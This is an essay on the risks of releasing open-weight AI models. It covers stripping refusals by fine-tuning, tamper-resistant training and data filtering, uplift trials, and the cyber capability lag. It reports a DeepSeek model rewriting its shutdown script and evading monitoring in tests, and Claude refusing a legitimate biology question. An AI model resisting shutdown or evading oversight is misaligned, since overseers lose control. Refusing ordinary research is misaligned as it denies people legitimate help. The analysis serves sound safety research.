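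That is a serious concession about well-funded adversaries, and a developer with poor security may lose the option to wait. But it doesn't apply to opportunists, who would download a file but never break into an AI company. Commey notes that release gives them nearly the whole capability at once, and counts irreversibility as a further drawback of open weights. Theft is also less damaging than publication if the thief keeps the model secret. Even if a theft did as much harm as a release, waiting would still be better in the earlier example unless the chance of theft during the test exceeded 64%. Anyone who fears theft also accepts that it matters who has the weights, which is more a reason to guard them better than to publish them.

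The objection from power is harder to answer, because withholding a model may also have irreversible effects and so need the same special care as releasing it. A company or government that alone controls the best models might use them to gain a position that nobody can later challenge. Sunstein warns that every option in a decision may bring irreversible losses, and Commey includes political capture among the possible one-time losses from closed access. If the delay in the example carried a 6.4% chance of a permanent loss of 50, waiting would be worth no more than releasing at once. A three-month test is unlikely to carry so large a risk, but keeping every frontier model closed for many years might.

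The developer also decides when to stop waiting, and its interests may differ from the public's. Habibi's results suggest that a company will be least willing to open its model when its lead is largest, so it could keep postponing release indefinitely. One way to prevent this is to set a release date in advance and let only a failed safety test postpone it. Commey analyses a policy that sets such a date and gives chosen defenders the model earlier. The head start helps only if they have their protections in place before that date and before attackers obtain a substitute.

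## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

A release can't be undone, which would matter much less if the model stayed safe no matter who ran it. Some safeguards are released with the weights, but people can easily remove most of those developers now use. Newer safeguards against certain kinds of dangerous knowledge take longer to remove, though they probably do little to stop people from using the model for hacking.

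*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four things a developer can do: keep dangerous abilities out of the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, put filters and monitors around it, or control who may use it. Only the first two are built into the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets the model without the developer's filters, monitors or access rules. Filters can be downloaded separately. For example, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such a filter is useful to a company that wants to keep its own chatbot safe, but an attacker will leave it out.

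### Trained refusals

Near the end of training, developers usually teach the model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of refusals. This changes whether the model answers but has little effect on the information stored in its weights. Someone who has the weights can train the model a little further on examples in which it complies.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested how removing refusals affects Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They counted how many dangerous questions each model would answer, and tested its knowledge separately with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and hacking. As released, the Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions about biology. After further training on a few dozen examples, they answered up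 to 95%, and their knowledge scores hardly changed. The retraining made most of them 10 to 30 percentage points worse at ordinary trivia, but a second technique, which needs no training, removed the refusals without this loss.

People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's guardrails. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may therefore make it less safe without realising it, and then offer it to the public.

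Removing safeguards exposes more dangerous capability in larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues scored each model by multiplying the share of dangerous questions it answered by its accuracy on a knowledge test. They called the difference in score between a model with its safeguards removed and the original version the "safety gap". The smallest Llama model got about 55% of the test's biology questions right and the largest about 85%. If both answered 95% of dangerous questions once their safeguards were removed, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. Nearly all the original models scored below 0.05, whatever their size, because refusals kept their scores low.

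The measure is crude, and the researchers tried it on only two families of models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the smallest Llama model's 55% shows little real knowledge. The safety gap probably widens faster than these scores suggest. But a model that does well on multiple-choice questions may still be unable to guide someone through making a weapon.

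A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish learns how well the refusals work, but not how dangerous the model is without them. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models with the refusals removed. Developers can run such tests before release, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses.

Some open-weight models will carry out potentially harmful tasks without anyone removing their safeguards. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time of its tests. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that when SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses), the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7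 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

SaferAI also estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields. The comparison with Claude on hacking is unreliable if Claude never finished the benchmark, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Filters around Claude may also explain part of the difference in refusals.

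Z.AI could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more, which would have stopped some casual misuse but not a determined user. In its full assessment, CAISI tested how well the model resisted jailbreaks, prompts written to get round refusals, but noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well it resists prompts. Closed models have jailbreaks too. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI, the non-profit where Dombrowski and colleagues work, found hundreds in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, xAI and Google can patch them.

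### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. One approach repeatedly simulates attempts to bring back the harmful behaviour during training, and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. TAR simulates an attacker who changes the weights, while latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations. A third method, circuit breaking, trains the model to produce scrambled activations for text on a hazardous subject and unchanged activations for other text.

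O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. They tested circuit breaking with and without latent adversarial training. Both versions did well against hostile prompts, but fine-tuning undid them. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking, so an attacker would not need hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which a few hundred rounds of fine-tuning, or fewer, defeated the safeguards of the time.

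Unlearning has the more ambitious aim of removing a subject from a model that has already learned it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in hazardous text, on a model with 800 million weights. At first MaxEnt seemed to work, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a removed subject restored the model almost to the level of one that had never unlearned it. The same amount of fine-tuning did much less for models that had never seen the subject, so MaxEnt had mostly suppressed the knowledge without deleting it.

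The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), still lists reliable unlearning as an open problem. It describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A few dozen examples can remove a refusal because they only have to change how the model responds, not teach it about viruses. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it, which takes much more text of the right kind.

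O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some models trained on ordinary data, and others on data without text related to biological threats. The researchers found that text by searching every document for terms drawn from 24,453 specialist documents. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the main training set. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

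The filtered models did no better than chance when the researchers tested their biothreat knowledge without showing them answer choices. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The models still showed substantial resistance, and filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not give them this knowledge.

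This is much better than the earlier results, but the attack was not large. It took about 17 hours on two accelerators, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to do that much could continue for longer at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining good training material. WMDP and its accompanying texts, a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to produce. The researchers published their models and code but withheld the filtered-out documents as a precaution.

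Filtering is less of an obstacle to a well-funded group, which could collect similar material again because much of the filtered text came from the public web. Tse and colleagues warn that one group's modified version can then spread to many other people, so only one group has to succeed. Filtering therefore has to deter anyone who is able to restore the knowledge and willing to share the result.

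A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the right paper can read it. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less convincing for a model that can search hundreds of papers and work out how their results fit together.

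### Filtering at larger scale

How well filtering works on larger models is also uncertain. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, which were weaker than other open models of their size. Roland and colleagues later tested filtering on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. For each filtered model, they measured what fraction of its training an unfiltered model of the same size needed to predict text on the removed subjects equally well. They call this fraction the compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means filtering made no difference, and 0.5 means the filtered model predicts this text only as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through training.

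As the models grew, the ratio for the removed subjects fell and fine-tuning restored less of the lost ability. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which filtering doesn't prevent. They think larger models also learn the details of each subject, but filtered ones miss the details of the removed subjects.

These results are encouraging but don't yet show that filtering makes a large model safe. The researchers used the same amount of fine-tuning data at every size, so their attack shrank relative to the original training as the models grew, which explains part of the increase in resistance. The ratio also compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, but someone who downloads a model cares about its absolute ability. Roland and colleagues note in their shorter account of the work that the bigger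 filtered models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A frontier model might be able to infer some of the removed material from general biology.

### Modular training

Filtering has a commercial disadvantage as well. It produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that wants to offer virology abilities to vetted laboratories but not to the public has to train two models. Roland and colleagues, most of them at AE Studio and two at Anthropic, developed a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) that provides both versions from a single training run.

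GRAM adds small blocks of extra weights to each layer of the model, one block for each sensitive subject. When the training program trains the model on a virology text, it switches on the virology block alongside the shared weights. It always updates the block but only sometimes updates the shared weights, so most virology-specific knowledge collects in the block. The developer can delete that block after training, leaving a model that performs much like one that never saw virology texts.

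The first test used a very small model and two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics. With the relevant block removed, the model had a compute ratio of 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without any such stories. The ratio remains this high because most of what helps a model predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English.

The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM removed the chosen subjects about as well as filtering and resisted fine-tuning much better than MaxEnt. One training run with four blocks gives sixteen possible combinations of abilities, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

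GRAM had its clearest advantage when the training data was poorly labelled. The researchers removed the labels from half of the data. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general text, which let much of the sensitive material through. The average compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a block has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts. Developers rarely have perfect labels for a training set the size of the web, so this advantage could matter a great deal.

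GRAM might make developers more willing to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights they release. A company could serve the complete model to vetted customers and publish a version without the sensitive blocks, so it would not have to give up those abilities in its own product or pay for a second training run. But anyone who stole the complete weights would also get the blocks.

The evidence is still preliminary. Roland and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, though their models were also smaller. They expect an attacker with much more data could partly restore even a filtered model. They don't know whether the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would weaken the separation between the blocks and the shared weights. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models. In a July 2026 statement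 from Anthropic, Amodei called modular training potentially promising for open-weight models, but wanted testing before release to establish whether it reduces the risk enough.

### Which risks lasting safeguards could reduce

Filtering and modular training look most useful against biological weapons, because the dangerous knowledge is specialised, it appears in a small share of documents, and most users would not notice its absence. The same may be true of some knowledge about chemical and nuclear weapons, although there is less direct evidence. Even for biology, these methods make the knowledge harder but not impossible to restore, and the published tests come from small models.

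Hacking is a much harder case. A model that can find and repair a fault in a program already has much of the ability needed to exploit one. A developer could filter out texts about attacks, but the model would still learn to read code, look for mistakes and test whether a change works. Removing those abilities would make the model useless for programming, and programmers are among the developer's most valuable customers. Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no method for separating abilities that overlap this much.

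Their success with cybersecurity doesn't contradict this. The cybersecurity material consisted of research papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. They left ordinary code in the general training data and did not test whether the model could break into computer systems.

Fraud, propaganda and harassment need even less specialised knowledge, since a model that can write persuasive letters can also write fraudulent ones. Filtering training data has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data. If they are right, filtering will do little to correct a model's harmful tendencies, including any that appear without a malicious user.

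A developer might therefore be able to publish a capable model that offers limited help with biological weapons. But none of these methods is a tested way to publish a model that is excellent at programming and poor at hacking.

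## More actors and misuse: the added risk of a release

People can remove most safeguards from downloaded weights, so a release makes a model's dangerous abilities available to anyone who can run it. The simplest argument that this makes a catastrophe more likely is that each extra person or group able to cause one adds to the chance that somebody will.

### The argument from numbers

Suppose every actor with the capability has the same probability, p, of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year, and they all act independently. The chance that none of n actors does so is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, ten actors give a risk of about 1% a year, and a thousand give about 63%. The risk also builds up over time because nobody can recall the weights, so ten actors give a risk of about 9.5% over ten years.

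The arithmetic is correct, but the 63% depends on assumptions that don't hold for the people who download a model. For example, they are not fully independent, because they all use the same model and may all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is good enough to help someone build a weapon. If it is, each actor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and if it isn't, they have none. The average chance per actor is still 0.1%, but the risk from a thousand actors is now 10% instead of 63%. With ten actors the risk is still about 1%, so the correction matters only when there are many actors.

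Actors also differ in intent, and almost nobody wants to cause a catastrophe. If only ten of the thousand would ever try, the risk falls back to 1%. However, dangerous people are probably a larger share of those who gain from a release than of those who download the model. A law-abiding biologist could probably have used a closed model instead, while someone whom a closed developer would have refused or banned could not easily have done so.

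Lack of skill and other obstacles reduce the figure further. Even with excellent advice, an attacker needs materials, equipment, money and secrecy. If only one in fifty of the attempts behind the original 0.1% got past these obstacles, a thousand actors would create a risk of 2% a year.

When each actor has only a small chance of causing harm, the total risk is close to the sum of those chances. The number of downloads therefore matters much less than how much the model raises those chances for the few people who would use it to do harm.

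### From ordinary users to states

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users run the model unmodified, perhaps with a jailbreak they found online. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single server with free tools. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software that lets it carry out long tasks. Well-resourced actors, including some states, have expertise, data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's.

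A release helps these groups in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, but still lack expertise and the means to do the physical work. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. States gain the least relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, secret data and advanced laboratories.

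The groups also affect each other, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. Suppose a hundred teams could do this and each independently had a 3% chance of publishing its version. There would be about a 95% chance that at least one would publish. This reasoning fits safeguard removal well, because stripping out refusals takes little skill and the people who do it need not intend any harm. "Uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

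A model specially trained to help make weapons is less likely to become widely available than one that has only been trained not to refuse. The weapons training needs scarce data and expertise, and a state or terrorist group that had done it would have good reasons to keep the result to itself. Ordinary users can therefore expect to find a version that doesn't refuse, but not necessarily one with new dangerous abilities.

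### Marginal risk

People can already use other tools to do much of what an open-weight model can do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore focuses on marginal risk, which is how far open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow.

The added risk of releasing a model depends on what attackers could already use. The model may add a great deal to what an attacker could do with a search engine. It adds less if the attacker could have jailbroken a closed model, and almost nothing if an equally capable open model is already available. The comparison with existing open models is the most favourable to release, and each release raises that baseline, making it easier to judge that the next model adds little risk.

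Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. For biological misuse, they might look like this:

| Step | Question | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | For example, someone without training tries to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
| Existing risk | How likely is the harm without open models? | What that person could do with textbooks, web searches and closed models |
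| Existing defences | What already stands in the way? | Controls on materials and DNA synthesis, and immunity to known diseases |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | Trials comparing people who have the model with people who have only the alternatives |
| Ease of defence | Could new or better defences offset the addition? | Stricter checks on DNA orders, for example |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer? | How fast models improve, and whether tests predict success in a laboratory |

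They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The 2023 study on biological weapons by Gopal and colleagues described the threat clearly but did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet, or consider how easily someone could jailbreak a closed model. Two other studies had by then found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack.

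This was a fair criticism of the evidence, but a lack of evidence of marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh marginal risk against the benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

A test can't measure what a model adds to an attacker's abilities unless the developer first decides what those abilities are. Developers often fail to do this. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026. Magic, which builds coding models, described one attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, but the policies of Nvidia, Cohere and Naver described no attackers.

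### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made one of the most detailed public attempts to measure marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch.

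They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers and adjusts its weights to make them more likely. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on a mixture of public and internal questions. It was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in lab protocols, so they had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. They also trained a version for hacking, but the training improved its hacking only a little.

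They then compared the biology version with three leading open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. That version of o3 represented what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
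| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Explaining failures in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

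Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and decided that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach that level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

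In a later summary, Zhang writes that the study concluded the release could add new biological capabilities, but he omits that the authors expected the addition to be small. He also puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on the test of unwritten know-how, whereas in the paper, the fine-tuned version scores one point higher than o3.

The study probably overstates what gpt-oss added beyond existing open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training. But it may understate what gpt-oss added beyond closed models. Real o3 customers faced refusals, monitoring and the risk of a ban, whereas the comparison assumes that an attacker could get round all of these. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker might have better data or tools than they used. OpenAI was also assessing a model that it wanted to release.

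The result doesn't apply to the much more capable open models of 2026, but gpt-oss is now used as a comparison for later releases. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies releasing a Meta coding model partly on the ground that the model was no more capable in biology than gpt-oss and other open models.

### Evidence on biological misuse

OpenAI tested what a model could do by itself. Uplift trials instead compare people who have a model with people who don't, to find out how much it helps them.

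AI models can help novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the web with novices who also had several leading models from mid-2025. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems. They also beat experts who had only the web on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models were mostly closed, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses. An open model of similar ability would therefore have added less to what novices could already do than a comparison with web search suggests.

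Laboratory work is a harder test of whether AI models help novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 who had only the web.

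That is reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants with AI had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is therefore quite possible that AI gave a moderate benefit or none.

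Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work, may have been a smaller obstacle than the trial first suggested. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had requested the right pieces of DNA for the assembly task but only 12 succeeded, which seemed to make tacit knowledge the main obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% to as much as 41%.

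Bad advice from the models had caused some of these failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. The researchers think future trials could find a larger benefit. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

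Closed models have also become more restrictive since those trials, so releasing an open model of the same ability now adds more risk. *BioTIER* (2026) describes the precautions taken with Claude Opus 4.8 because of evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known kinds of biological weapon. Google also took precautions with Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, although it placed both below its critical level.

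*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes an informal test from September 2026 in which several models were asked how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells, a process that helps laboratories look for microbes in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, refused on biosecurity grounds. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered, and a molecular biologist scored their best answers at 85%. The question was legitimate, so the test shows how the restrictions affect ordinary researchers, but it also shows that a closed model's refusal does little to stop someone who can ask an open one.

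The evidence suggests that releasing a leading open-weight model added little biological risk in mid-2025 and probably adds more now, because models give better advice and closed competitors guard their models more closely. The size of the increase is very uncertain. The trials' results can't simply be combined, because helping someone with a written problem differs from helping them grow cells.

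### Recorded misuse and the absence of catastrophe

The clearest recorded harm from open models is the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent. Users bypassed Stable Diffusion's filters to make such images after Stability AI released the model's weights in August 2022. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. People could already fake these images with Photoshop, but open models let them train a version on a particular person and share it with others who had no technical skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so controlling who has them is hardly feasible.

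This confirms that many people can use a model that one person has modified. But it is weak evidence about weapons, because faking an image requires no laboratory and far more people want to do that than to build a weapon.

There is much less evidence on catastrophic misuse. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats such an attack as a future event, though it notes that developers and government institutes now consider it a credible concern. By December 2026, nearly two years had passed since DeepSeek released R1. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe from open models had been 63%, the chance of two years without one would have been 14%. At a yearly risk of 10%, that chance would have been 81%, and at 1%, 98%.

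Two quiet years are therefore strong evidence against the most alarming estimates, but they barely help distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk. For most of that time, the available models were also weaker than today's. An attacker may also need years to prepare, so an attempt that began with a recent model might not have come to light yet.

Failed or unfinished attempts would be better evidence, since there should be more of them than successful attacks. A company that hosts its own model can look for them. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases of concerning biological research by scientists using Claude, which Anthropic found and blocked. If the scientists had used an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could have noticed.

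### Loss of control

Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm, but an AI system might also cause harm that nobody intended. In a loss of control, a system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, perhaps because it has copied itself to other machines or prevented them from shutting it down. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework because they find "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

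Open release plausibly increases the risk of a model misbehaving and causing harm. Everyone who runs a downloaded model decides how closely to watch it, which passwords and accounts to give it, and how to switch it off. More operators will mean more careless ones. The objection that few people want to cause a catastrophe has less force here, because carelessness is far more common. An operator may also make a model misbehave by accident, as the experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code showed. If a released model turns out to behave dangerously, its developer can't shut down everyone's copies.

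Tse and colleagues' discussion of threats supports part of this argument. They count human error and a model's own misaligned aims among the possible sources of harm, and they accept that open weights widen every category. This makes it harder to justify leaving out loss of control entirely.

But the risk doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of operators. Unmodified copies of a model share the same tendencies, so if one copy would not resist a shutdown, the others probably wouldn't either under similar conditions. Most careless operators also have little computing power. The most capable models run inside the companies that developed them, with far more computing power and access to the companies' own research, so losing control of a model there would probably be more dangerous. Open release may therefore cause more small incidents without adding much to the risk of a catastrophe,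 at least while open models lag behind and cannot keep themselves running.

An assessment of DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro 0813, published in November 2026, provides some direct evidence. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.AI, to do the assessment. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests and that DeepSeek did not review or change the findings. *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) reports that, in tests of whether the model would resist being switched off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

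This supports the argument about careless operators, because it shows that a precaution they might leave out makes a large difference. It doesn't come close to showing that open release could lead to a catastrophe. 范 reports that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. The model also often recognised that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. The two percentages compare the same model with and without safeguards. Anyone hosting the weights could install those safeguards, so the percentages don't measure the difference between open and closed release.

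Even the 12% is high for a model with its safeguards on. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group had found in October that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Its safety controls were nevertheless stronger than those of earlier versions.

According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must remove its external safeguards and test the model again, including for loss of control.

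## Attackers, defenders and the time between closed and open models

Closed models usually gain a new ability some months before any open-weight model does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this lag as "preparation time", because defenders can use the closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers can download an equally capable model.

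The lag between closed and open models is useful only if defenders can prepare before it ends. To prepare for hacking, they need to get access to the closed model while it is still ahead, use it to find flaws in their software, write and test repairs, and get people to install them. If, to use invented figures, access took one month, searching one, repairs two and installation two, the lag would have to be longer than six months.

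In practice, defenders repair some flaws long before others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a closed model finds 10,000 flaws and programmers can repair 1,000 a month. After a five-month lag, half the flaws remain. A sixth month would let the programmers repair another 1,000, but twice as many programmers would have repaired all 10,000 in five months. Faster repairs can therefore help more than a longer lag.

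Anthropic tried to use the lag in this way in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The figure does not measure how many were repaired.

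### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the lag in hacking ability, based on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen needed only a technical background, and eight would normally need more than ten years' experience in security. The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

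On the narrow tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, before stalling at around step 11. AISI therefore estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models it tested from January to September 2025.

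The estimate fits the best open model better than it fits the others. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. So V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on that test.

Open models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would help little if the model kept getting stuck at the same step. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and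 AISI ran the open models on other companies' machines, so the real costs may differ.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also used fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and the networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results don't apply to other abilities, such as biology. The lag may be longer in hacking than in general ability, since Raschka's comparison in December put the best open model only about three months behind overall.

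### A wider gap in building attacks

Finding a flaw in a program is easier than building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. The US government's testers at CAISI measured how well models build exploits with ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model gets a faulty copy of the engine and the patch that corrects it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running the attacker's code. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21%, far below the best closed models, although CAISI put its overall hacking ability only four months behind.

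AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code, while the leading US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

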